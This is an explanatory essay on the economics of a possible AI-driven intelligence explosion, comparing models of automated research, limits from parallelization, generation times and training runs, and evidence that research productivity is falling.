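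Suppose that A measures how efficiently AI software uses computing power. If a new algorithm halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. With all the research automated, research effort is therefore proportional to A:

E = kA

Here k is a constant that depends on how many chips the company has. Substituting kA for E in the idea production function gives:

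growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A only if the exponent λ − β is above zero, so λ must be larger than β. Since r is λ divided by β, r must be above 1.

When A doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, which multiplies A's growth rate by 2^λ. But new ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If the first effect is larger, each doubling of A takes less time than the last. If the two are equal, A keeps growing at the same rate. If the second is larger, growth slows even though AI does all the research and the AI workforce never stops growing.

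The loop would slow sharply with the values from the earlier worked example, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. Each doubling of A would take about 3.1 times as long as the one before, so if the first took six months, the second would take about 19 months and the third about five years. Those values describe the whole American economy. The case for an explosion depends on AI research having much higher returns than research in general.

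Historical data can test this, at least in principle. In the model, the steady growth rate of A equals r times the growth rate of effort, so r is above 1 if A has grown faster than the effort that produced it. Epoch AI describes this comparison as the conventional way to infer whether the loop would explode.

The threshold of 1 holds only if research effort is proportional to A. That is plausible when A measures how efficiently AI systems run. But existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, and a company that trains more efficiently gets more capable models rather than more copies of the old ones. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, which they acknowledge is potentially questionable.

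The threshold would be higher if companies used gains in training efficiency only to run more copies of a model. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a rule of thumb that training efficiency must rise fourfold to halve the cost of running a model. By that rule, effort would grow with the square root of A, and r would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. But if more capable systems are worth far more than a larger number of weaker ones, as the chess example suggests, effort could grow faster than A, and progress could accelerate even with r somewhat below 1.

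### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of very uncertain estimates for three subfields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements now take to halve the computing power needed for training.

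The pace of progress is ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Most of the speed-up comes late:

| Doublings completed | Months since the start | Length of the latest doubling | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 months | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 10.6 | 2.6 months | 2.3 times |
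| 5 | 14.1 | 1.5 months | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 16.1 | 0.9 months | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 17.3 | 0.5 months | 11.4 times |

At ten times the starting pace, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks.

The example is cautious in starting from the present pace, which leaves out the initial jump a company would get from adding millions of AI researchers. If that jump were large, the whole process would be faster.

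The parameters are more generous. With λ at 1.40, twice as many researchers make about 2.6 times as much progress, although duplicated work should keep the figure below 2. If λ is 0.75 and r is unchanged, β is about 0.54, each doubling takes about 87 percent as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 30 months. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. The length of the first doubling also matters. If it is six months, which Forethought judged reasonable in 2025, the original parameters give a tenfold speed-up in about 23 months.

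All of these results assume that r stays above 1 and that nothing else limits progress. In two of the three subfields, the 90 percent range for r extends below 1. By the third doubling, A doubles in less time than a large training run, which can take three months or more today. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that the length of the development cycle becomes a limit when research is very fast.

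If λ and β never changed and nothing else interfered, A would become infinite after about 19 months, less than two months after the ninth doubling. Chan and colleagues say the model breaks down at this point, because researchers have to solve some problems in order and hardware speed is limited. They add that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits.

An explosion in their sense can happen long before that. The tenfold speed-up requires A to grow about 360-fold, or 8.5 doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models need roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. If so, there is room for nearly 17 doublings before AI learns as efficiently as a person, and they think the ultimate limit is probably far beyond the brain. Their estimate depends on a rough guess about how much computation a brain does, but even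 if it is 100 times too high, there is room for about ten doublings, slightly more than the speed-up requires.

### A century of invention in ten years

Fast progress in AI software would not by itself produce new medicines or power stations. MacAskill and Moorhouse try to calculate what an enormous number of AI researchers would do for technology in general. They ask what it would take to fit a century of progress, at the average pace of the last hundred years, into a decade. This is the same tenfold increase that Benjamin Jones uses to define transformative AI. If technology had advanced ten times as fast from 1925, people would have first walked on the moon in 1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific.

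With the values from the earlier worked example, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, a tenfold speed-up again takes about 22 times as many researchers immediately, and then 40 percent more every year. After ten years, research effort has to be about 620 times its original level. If the initial increase in researchers is gradual, the final level has to be higher.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think an AI workforce could grow that fast. In early 2025 they estimated that the cost of running a model at a given level of ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold each year. Their decade starts when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do, which they expect within 20 years and perhaps much sooner.

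Their conservative scenario is considerably slower than these trends. It assumes that power shortages have stopped training runs from growing and that AI does not accelerate its own improvement. Each year, algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power for running AI systems doubles, so research effort grows fivefold, or about ten million-fold over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that technology would end the decade at about 50 times its starting level, which is more than 300 years of progress at the old rate. Solving their equation exactly, with effort growing fivefold a year from the start, gives about 33 times, or 280 years, which is still far more than the century of progress they set out to explain.

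This argument does not require r to be above 1. In the conservative scenario, the AI workforce grows because companies keep building computers and improving algorithms, much as they do now. Someone who doubts that AI would improve itself explosively could still accept that it would speed up invention in other fields, if AI systems can do the work of human researchers and their number keeps growing for ten years.

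The weakest assumption is that thinking can take the place of everything else that goes into research. Scientists also need laboratories, equipment and time for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this by splitting research effort into cognitive work, C, and physical inputs, P:

research effort = C^0.7 · P^0.3

The 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that pays for labour. If P never grows, the tenfold jump on the first day requires about 3.7 times as much additional cognitive work as before. Even so, a 10^7-fold increase in C over ten years would produce about 170 years of progress with no new equipment.

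That result depends on the form of the equation, which implies that researchers can compensate for any shortage of equipment by thinking harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse give some reasons why this might be true over a wide range. AI researchers could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the rest. These are plausible ways to get more from a laboratory, but they are not evidence that extra thinking stays useful when it outgrows laboratory work a thousandfold or more.

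They also argue that slow fields need not hold back the average. Technology as a whole could advance by a century even if medicine made no progress, provided that mathematics, computer science and other fields that rely on thinking advanced enough. This is correct for an average, but it would not help a person waiting for a cancer treatment. The average also depends on how one weights the fields, because a field's share of the economy can shrink as the field becomes more productive, as farming's did in the United States.

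MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a less favourable equation, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell. In this version, AI researchers do the most easily divided work first, and the remaining work is increasingly hard to divide. The growth rate rises with the logarithm of research effort. A 10^7-fold increase in effort then raises the growth rate of technology about 13 times, from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent. This is still above the tenfold threshold, but the equation leaves out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the case is no longer clear once that tendency is included. The prediction of centuries of progress in a decade therefore depends much more on how well a vast number of researchers can divide their work than on exactly how many there are.

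### Research fields that feed one another

In their calculation, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat technology as a single quantity and take the growth of the AI workforce as given. Davidson and colleagues instead model several research sectors, in which discoveries and automation in one sector make researchers in the others more productive. For example, better chip design lets a software company run more AI researchers, and better software improves the AI systems that design chips.

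Such links can let two fields speed up together even if each would slow down alone. As a simplified example, suppose that AI does all the research on software and chips, and that r is 0.6 in both fields. If only software improves, progress fades because r is below 1. Now suppose both fields improve at a rate g. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of its software multiplied by the performance of its chips, so research effort grows at 2g. Each field can then sustain growth of 0.6 × 2g, or 1.2g, which exceeds g, so progress in both fields accelerates.

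Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and some of the additional output pays for more research. Suppose that the company in the simplified example also spends its growing income on more chips, so that the number of chips rises at rate g. Research effort then grows at 3g, and growth accelerates if r is above one-third. By the same logic, growth in their more general model becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

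They then run a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. If AI fully automates software research and does 5 percent of the research in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that quantities such as output and automated research labour become infinite in a finite time. Like the infinite speed in Solomonoff's model, this is best read as very fast growth that continues until something outside the equations stops it.

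The 5 percent figure is surprisingly small, which suggests that software research supplies much of the acceleration and that the other sectors need only modest automation to accelerate too. The simulation also assumes full automation of software research, so the six-year figure is not evidence of when that will happen. An economist who thinks AI systems will need human help with software research for decades can accept the calculation without expecting a singularity soon.

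The economic loop would be stronger if AI could also automate physical work, because extra income could then buy laboratories and factories without a matching increase in human workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a robot that costs $100,000 and fully replaces a worker on $50,000 a year. Working around the clock, it would put in roughly five times the worker's hours and do about $250,000 worth of work a year. After $25,000 for electricity, repairs and other costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months. Owners who reinvested the proceeds could double the number of robots about twice a year. No such robot exists yet, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. The example shows how large the incentive to build one would be, but gives little indication of how hard that is.

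Davidson and colleagues also find that explosive growth can still occur in their model when some research tasks are difficult to automate, provided AI takes over those tasks fast enough. That condition is hard to meet, because the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and his co-author Korinek, concede that nobody has data on which tasks those will be or how much they would slow the rest.

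## The case that invention speeds up until sequential steps limit it

Even if AI systems could do everything a human researcher does, they would still have to do some of it in order. A team can't analyse an experiment before running it, and often can't design the next experiment before seeing the results. Once every step has as many researchers as it can use, adding more does not shorten the sequence. People who take the middle position expect AI to end the shortage of researchers and greatly speed up invention, until the time these sequences take becomes the new limit.

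### The marginal returns to intelligence

An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots are of little use. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses this example in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists call the extra output from one more worker the marginal return to labour. Amodei thinks people should ask about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task and how soon.

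He imagines AI systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run as millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doubts that they would transform the world within days, but he finds it just as implausible that they would add very little. He lists five things that would limit them:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and scientists often need many experiments in sequence, each building on the last.
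- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even an extremely capable AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws cap such things as the number of transistors that fit on a chip.

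Many of these limits would loosen with time. For example, AI systems might help build a bigger accelerator or develop a laboratory method that replaces some animal experiments. Amodei therefore expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first and less later. But he thinks a major project may still have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten.

Amodei estimates that powerful AI could speed up progress in biology at least tenfold, so that the next 50 to 100 years of advances would take 5 to 10. He used to work in the field, and thinks that more than half of its progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as CRISPR gene editing. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to him that skill matters more than the length of experiments. Some discoveries also come long after they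 become possible. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large workforce could pursue many at once.

Amodei is very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as fast on average. Ten years leaves time for a series of attempts. In his view, sequential steps set a minimum time for each project, but many projects can run side by side, so total progress can still be very large.

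Amodei says himself that the tenfold figure is a guess. The CRISPR example also has a less optimistic reading. Biologists in the 1980s had many other promising ideas and could not know without testing them which would lead nowhere, so the chance to make the discovery earlier is easier to see in hindsight than it was then. Benjamin Jones has since built a model of research that quantifies the marginal returns to intelligence.

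AI research also has steps that must happen in order, even though it doesn't have to wait for cells to grow. Two papers from the summer of 2026 analyse how these steps would affect an intelligence explosion.

### How many researchers can work at once

If a company went from 2,000 human researchers to the 20 million AI researchers that Chan and colleagues estimate one company could run, it would have 10,000 times as many researchers. In the idea production function with λ = 0.75, progress would be 10,000^0.75 = 1,000 times as fast, and a year's worth of progress would take less than nine hours. Chan and colleagues do not claim this speedup, but the equation has no point at which extra researchers stop helping.

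The economist Philip Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding research effort can't speed up invention without limit. He gives the example of doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to identify possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. Better tools could shorten the process. With an accurate simulator of the production line, for instance, engineers could test many changes at the same time. But until they have such tools, the factory can use only so much research effort.

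In ordinary production, a company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by repeating what it already does. But two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery, because a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and then combine the results.

Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever lets research proceed in parallel, including methods for dividing up the research, carrying it out, coordinating the people or AI systems involved and combining what they find. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on teams of AI agents, which lets one project make good use of more computing power at once. In his model, the effective amount of research is either the research effort available or the effort that current parallelization technology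 can use, whichever is smaller. If a company's methods can usefully occupy at most 100,000 researchers, it would make no more progress with 20 million.

Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up with research effort in the past, and that a shortage of researchers was therefore the more important limit. Automation could reverse this by making the number of researchers grow extremely fast. He distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard models are right. If it improves more slowly, but faster than steady exponential growth requires, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

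The more cautious version of Chan and colleagues' example, with λ = 0.75 and β = 0.541, can illustrate the three cases. The number of AI researchers again doubles with A, the efficiency of AI software, but the company already has more of them than it can use:

| Growth in usable researchers each time A doubles | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 87% | Explosion at the standard pace |
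| 1.8-fold | 94% | Slower explosion |
| 1.65-fold | 100% | Steady exponential growth |

The differences in the left-hand column are small. If the company's methods could absorb only 1.65 times as many researchers after each doubling, instead of twice as many, the explosion would disappear. If the increase were even smaller, progress would slow down.

If AI algorithms have improved more slowly than the research effort behind them has grown, Trammell's analysis implies, like the standard models, that software progress on a fixed stock of chips would not explode. If they have improved faster, the standard models imply an explosion but Trammell's analysis does not, because the past record comes from a period when research effort was probably the scarcer of the two quantities. That record contains little information about what happens when there are more researchers than anybody can organise.

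### Waiting for results and coordinating researchers

Trammell shows why a company can't avoid sequential experiments by using enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, a model with 10 trillion of them would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. With today's technology, a device that stored them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose better when they know the results of earlier ones.

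Trammell distinguishes two obstacles to dividing up AI research. One is what he calls the serial depth of experiments. Some calculations in a training run can't start until earlier ones have finished. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but only technological advances, such as faster chips, shorten each experiment.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how sequential steps limit a speed-up. Suppose a project takes one researcher 100 days, and 5 of those days consist of steps that have to happen in order. Unlimited help can cut the project to 5 days, a 20-fold speed-up, but no further. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to work that people do with AI, and treats the novel part of a task as the sequential part. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person can reduce the 5 sequential days to half a day if they are spent thinking, but not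 if they are spent waiting for a training run.

Trammell's other obstacle is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results, spread across promising projects and combine what they find. *The Novelty Bottleneck* draws on Brooks's law that the burden of communication grows with the square of a team's size. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, while a million form about 500 billion. A sensible organisation would not have every pair talk, but it would then have to decide who needs to know what, and it would sometimes get this wrong.

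Copies of one model also share the same biases, so if one copy dismisses a promising idea, the others probably will too. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks today's AI systems are much less varied in their thinking than a human team of the same size, and that this is a severe limitation. He expects the limitation to ease eventually, because developers can alter a neural network far more freely than anyone can alter a brain.

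Yet AI researchers should also be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and copies can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell therefore thinks that switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together productively. But the shared knowledge that makes copies easy to coordinate is also much of the reason they share biases and tend to make the same mistakes, so a company that made its AI researchers more varied might have to give up some of that ease.

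After the jump, the number of AI researchers could keep growing until it reached the new ceiling. Progress would then depend on how fast parallelization technology improved, and improving it also takes sequential research steps.

Even a tight ceiling would limit only the gains from having more researchers. Trammell points out that AI systems could become more intelligent or get better at choosing projects. They also wouldn't leave to found rival companies, as human researchers do. A company that could usefully employ only 100,000 AI researchers would still benefit from making each of them better.

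Trammell argues that whether these constraints will prevent, or even delay, an intelligence explosion depends on a quantity that researchers have barely studied. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The experimenters would need to distinguish slowdowns caused by agents duplicating one another's work from those caused by the easy improvements running out. Until somebody runs this experiment, his model gives a reason to doubt precise forecasts of an explosion but does not provide a later date.

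### A minimum time for each round of improvement

Even a perfectly coordinated workforce needs time to turn its discoveries into a better AI system. Toby Ord of Oxford University calls the time for one round of this process the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026). He shows that it determines which kinds of explosive growth are possible.

Ord starts from the standard equation, which he writes as dA/dt = kA^r. His r is 1 + λ − β, whereas the returns to research effort, usually also written r, are λ/β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so either one shows whether progress accelerates. But their values can be very different. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, Ord's r is −0.65 and λ/β is about 0.31. In Chan and colleagues' main example, where λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, both are about 1.39, which makes them easy to confuse.

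When Ord's exponent is above 1, the equation has a vertical asymptote, meaning that A rises ever more steeply towards a certain date and passes every finite level before it. In this equation, all faster-than-exponential growth has such an asymptote.

The equation treats improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain immediately helps produce the next. Ord replaces this with separate rounds. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A can grow without bound before a given date only if infinitely many rounds finish by then. If every round takes some minimum time, such as a month or even a second, only finitely many can fit. The vertical asymptote is therefore impossible, however large the gains from each round.

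In the table, the first round takes six months and A starts at 1. The table compares a generation time that stays at six months with one that halves each round. One of the two right-hand columns gives A if it doubles every round. The other gives A if each round adds A² to it, so the proportional gain keeps rising.

| Rounds completed | Months elapsed, constant generation time | Months elapsed, halving generation time | A if it doubles each round | A if each round adds A² |
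|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 | 10.5 | 8 | 42 |
| 5 | 30 | 11.6 | 32 | about 3.3 million |
| 10 | 60 | 11.99 | 1,024 | a number with 209 digits |

With a constant generation time of six months, only two rounds finish in the first year. If A doubles each round, it grows exponentially. If each round adds A², A grows faster than any exponential but is still finite on every date. If the generation time instead halves each round, infinitely many rounds finish before the end of month 12, so A passes every level by then, even if each round adds only 1. Solomonoff's toy model reached infinite speed in the same way.

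An asymptote also requires the generation time to fall fast enough. If the nth round took 6/n months (6, then 3, then 2, then 1.5, and so on), the total time would still grow without limit, so only a finite number of rounds would fit before any given date.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. AI research contains many loops, and some are very short. An AI can redesign a model's surrounding software in seconds, while a better way to train models takes months and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process could take decades. But the short loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of gains quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

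He considers it plausible that each round would improve AI by a fixed proportion while the time per round fell towards some minimum. Growth would start out exponential, driven by human researchers. As AI took over the work and rounds got shorter, the growth rate would climb. Once rounds could get no shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, and eventually it would level off as AI approached some upper limit. The middle position is roughly this forecast.

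### What the limit means for forecasts

Ord's result rules out AI capabilities becoming literally infinite, which he doubts anyone in the field expects. Davidson and colleagues find a singularity within six years in their simulation, and Ord's argument gives a reason to distrust the last part of that curve. It applies much less to the earlier part, where a round of improvement is still short compared with A's doubling time.

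Very fast growth remains possible. If A doubles in each round and no round can take less than six months, A can grow up to 4-fold a year. If the minimum is one month, it can grow up to about 4,000-fold. Progress can also be dramatic without being faster than exponential. Ord points out that AI could make research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, and society would have to cope with a decade of AI progress every year.

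He also warns against reading too much into a short run of data. If some measure of AI grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, a forecaster using the standard equation might conclude that a singularity was coming. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would never reach an asymptote. To distinguish this pattern from a singularity, the forecaster would need to know how far the generation time could fall, and couldn't learn that from the growth figures alone.

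### Training runs

According to Chan and colleagues, the most important minimum time in AI research today is probably that of a large training run, which can take three months or more. At that rate, a company that needed a full run for each new generation of models could complete at most four a year, before counting the time to plan each run and test the finished model.

Training efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months, so if each generation were twice as efficient as the last, a three-month generation time would make progress only 1.5 times as fast as it is now. To be ten times as fast, each generation would need a much bigger gain:

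| Generation time | Generations a year | Gain needed per generation for ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | about 100-fold |
| 1 month | 12 | about 4.7-fold |
| 1 week | 52 | about 1.4-fold |

A 100-fold gain in one generation might be possible. Millions of AI researchers could collect many separate improvements while the previous model was still training, and the next run could include them all. But the company would have only four chances a year to test how those improvements worked together at full scale. Chan and colleagues caution that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, although researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases.

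Even if a company started a three-month training run every month, and so finished a model every month, researchers designing each run could use only models that had already finished training. An improvement in one model would therefore still take at least three months to help produce a later one.

However, Chan and colleagues mention ways round the limit, such as continuing to improve a model after its main training run. This post-training could make the loop much shorter than three months, but it is unclear how much it can improve a model before the company needs a new one. Ord's doubts about short loops also apply here.

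More efficient training would also help. If training became four times as efficient, a company could match its present model in about three weeks instead of three months, or keep the run at three months and get a better model. Competition has tended to reward the better model, so the length of training runs is partly a choice. If faster rounds of self-improvement became valuable enough, companies might accept a smaller gain from each run to get more runs. Forethought has explored how far AI systems could shorten the training of their successors. Ord expects training time to reach a point where they can't shorten it further.

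*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a forum post about recursive self-improvement (RSI), gives the most detailed account of a world where this minimum holds. Its author expects that AI systems will reason 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people but will learn deep new skills only when somebody trains the next model, which takes weeks or months. Automating the human part of the process would then help only modestly, because most of the delay comes from the training itself. Smaller models would train faster, but the author thinks they would not be capable enough to do the research.

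The post then estimates how late a rapid takeoff could come if nobody found a better way for AI to learn. AI systems would first make robots useful, and robots would build more robots and eventually far more computers. By about 2044 to 2050, the world would be adding computing power 1,000 times as fast, and each round of improvement would take a thousandth of the time. That last step is doubtful because a three-month run would have to finish in about two hours. By Trammell's argument about serial depth, more chips mainly let a company run more experiments at once and do not shorten the sequence of calculations within a run by the same factor.

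Even so, the author presents 2050 as an upper bound and gives a 50 percent chance of takeoff by 2032. The difference comes mostly from the chance that somebody will invent a more efficient way for AI systems to learn as they work. A system that could learn new skills within hours could improve before its successor was trained. Training runs may therefore limit progress only as long as present methods are used, and millions of AI researchers would have a strong reason to look for better ones.

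Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how much slow processes such as training would hold back an intelligence explosion. AI companies hold much of the relevant information, and Ord suggests that governments could require the leading ones to report their generation times.

Training runs could also delay the first transformative system, before any explosion begins. If each generation takes three months, building that system will take at least two and a half years if it is ten generations away, or six months if it is two, however many AI researchers help. Nobody knows how many generations remain, and AI researchers might reduce the number by making each generation a bigger advance.

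## Whether research productivity is falling

How fast AI researchers could advance a technology depends on how much harder each advance makes the next one. The standard evidence comes from Bloom and colleagues, who compared progress with research effort across the American economy, in several industries and in individual firms. They found research productivity falling almost everywhere. Their critics mostly accept that research spending has risen enormously, but dispute what the study counts as an idea and how well it measures progress.

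### How the study measures effort and progress

To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues divide spending on research and development by the average income of men with at least four years of college. If a firm spends $10 million on research and such a worker earns $100,000, the firm's effort is 100 researchers. If its spending and the wage both double, its effort is still 100. Dividing by a price index instead would make a constant team of researchers look like a growing one, because wages rise faster than prices in a growing economy.

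Progress is usually measured as a percentage growth rate. For the whole economy, this is the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic growth that additional labour and capital don't explain. Research productivity is therefore constant if the same number of researchers keeps producing the same percentage growth.

Research productivity can appear to fall across a whole economy even when it is constant for each product. Suppose 100 researchers work on 10 products, and later 1,000 work on 100 products. Each product still has 10 researchers and improves as fast as before, so total research effort has risen tenfold but growth is no faster. Several economists had used this argument to defend models with constant research productivity, and Bloom and colleagues responded by examining single products, diseases and firms.

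### Results for the economy, chips, crops, medicine and firms

The table gives the main results from the 2017 version of the study. Bloom and colleagues' 2020 article reports the same 18-fold rise in the number of researchers needed to keep chip density doubling.

| Measure of progress | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
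| US total factor productivity | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 5.1% |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 9.9% |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 7.3% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 3.4% |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.1% |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 3.5% |
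| Years of life saved, cancer | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold | 5.1% |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | 7.2% |
| Sales of individual firms | 3 decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 11.1% |

For the economy, most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from the 23-fold rise in effort, and slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two. Research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports that the number of full-time American researchers rises at much the same pace as effort measured by spending, and that including researchers in other rich countries would make the decline as large or larger. The research blog Nintil points to a 2020 follow-up by Boeing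 and Hünermund, who applied the method outside the United States.

The chip result is about Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth, 35 percent a year, held steady for more than four decades. Bloom and colleagues added up research at 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment. Depending on how much of each company's research they counted as relevant, effort rose between 8-fold and 26-fold. Counting only Intel would have overstated the fall in research productivity, putting it at 347-fold, because Intel did just 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971 and its later growth mostly reflects its own success.

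Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The figures in the table count only research to breed or genetically modify better plants. If research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, effort on corn rises about 5-fold instead of 23-fold, and research productivity falls 12-fold. On this broader count, cotton is the only case in the study where research productivity rises, by 1.3 percent a year.

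For cancer and heart disease, Bloom and colleagues estimate how many years of life people gain when fewer die of the disease. They multiply the share of deaths the disease causes by the years each victim loses and by the percentage fall in the death rate. If cancer causes a fifth of deaths and each victim loses 10 years, a 5 percent fall in cancer mortality adds 0.2 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.1 years to the average life.

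"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures medical research effort by counting publications on clinical trials, because good figures for research spending on each disease were not available. In 1985, each such publication on cancer was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one year. However, research productivity for cancer had risen for about a decade before this decline, which suggests that a field can get easier before it gets harder. If all cancer publications are counted, not just those on clinical trials, productivity falls only 1.2-fold over the whole period.

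The evidence from firms is broader but less direct. Bloom and colleagues treat growth in a firm's sales, market value or employment as a sign of new ideas, and leave out decades in which the firm shrank. Research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of firms. Some of this decline probably has little to do with ideas, because sales depend on much besides research and successful firms tend to grow more slowly once they are large.

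### Returns to research effort

These figures also give a value for r, the returns to research effort, which is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of effort.

For the American economy, TFP grew by about 1.5 percent a year and research effort by 4.3 percent:

r = 1.5 / 4.3 ≈ 0.35

The study's own β of 3.4 gives a slightly lower r of 0.29, because the study treats the slowdown in growth as a further sign of diminishing returns. If wages for researchers of constant quality rose 1 percent a year faster than the study's wage series, the appendix puts β at 2.5, which gives an r of 0.4. All of these r values are well below 1.

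For chips, the number of transistors grew by 35 percent a year and research effort by 6.8 percent:

r = 35 / 6.8 ≈ 5.1

The narrowest count of the industry's research gives a value of about 7, and the broadest gives about 5. The appendix also measures the chip industry's progress by TFP instead of transistors, which puts β at 0.3 and r at a little over 3.

By these figures, chip research became 18 times less productive, but its r was still far above the threshold for acceleration. Falling research productivity shows only that β is above zero, whereas fully automated research accelerates if β is below λ. If β is between zero and λ, research gets steadily harder, but the automated workforce grows fast enough to compensate.

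Historically, each doubling of chip density took about 14 percent more researchers than the last. If the researchers were programs running on the chips they design, and twice the transistors could run twice as many programs, each doubling would also double the number of researchers. The next doubling would then take 57 percent as long, provided that no researchers duplicated each other's work.

The same calculation gives a very different result for the whole economy, where total factor productivity (TFP) takes about 46 years to double at 1.5 percent a year and research effort grows about sevenfold in that time. If the research workforce only doubled over that period, the next doubling of TFP would take more than three times as long.

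*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that ideas get harder to find but people also get better at finding them, and that growth depends on the balance between the two. Growth has accelerated over the very long run, so the second effect has generally been stronger.

The chip figure needs some caution because chip companies used lasers, materials and software invented in other fields, and the study does not count the research effort behind them. Bloom and colleagues point out that this outside help would make chip research look more productive, so it can't explain the decline they found. But the outside help does inflate r. An AI company that automated only chip research could not assume that progress in the supporting fields would speed up to match.

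Both values of r also overstate what additional researchers could achieve by themselves. Bloom and colleagues divide total R&D spending by a wage to get the number of researchers the money could have hired, but that spending also covers equipment and materials. Growth in this number has therefore historically meant more people and more equipment together, whereas AI could increase the amount of thinking without adding laboratories.

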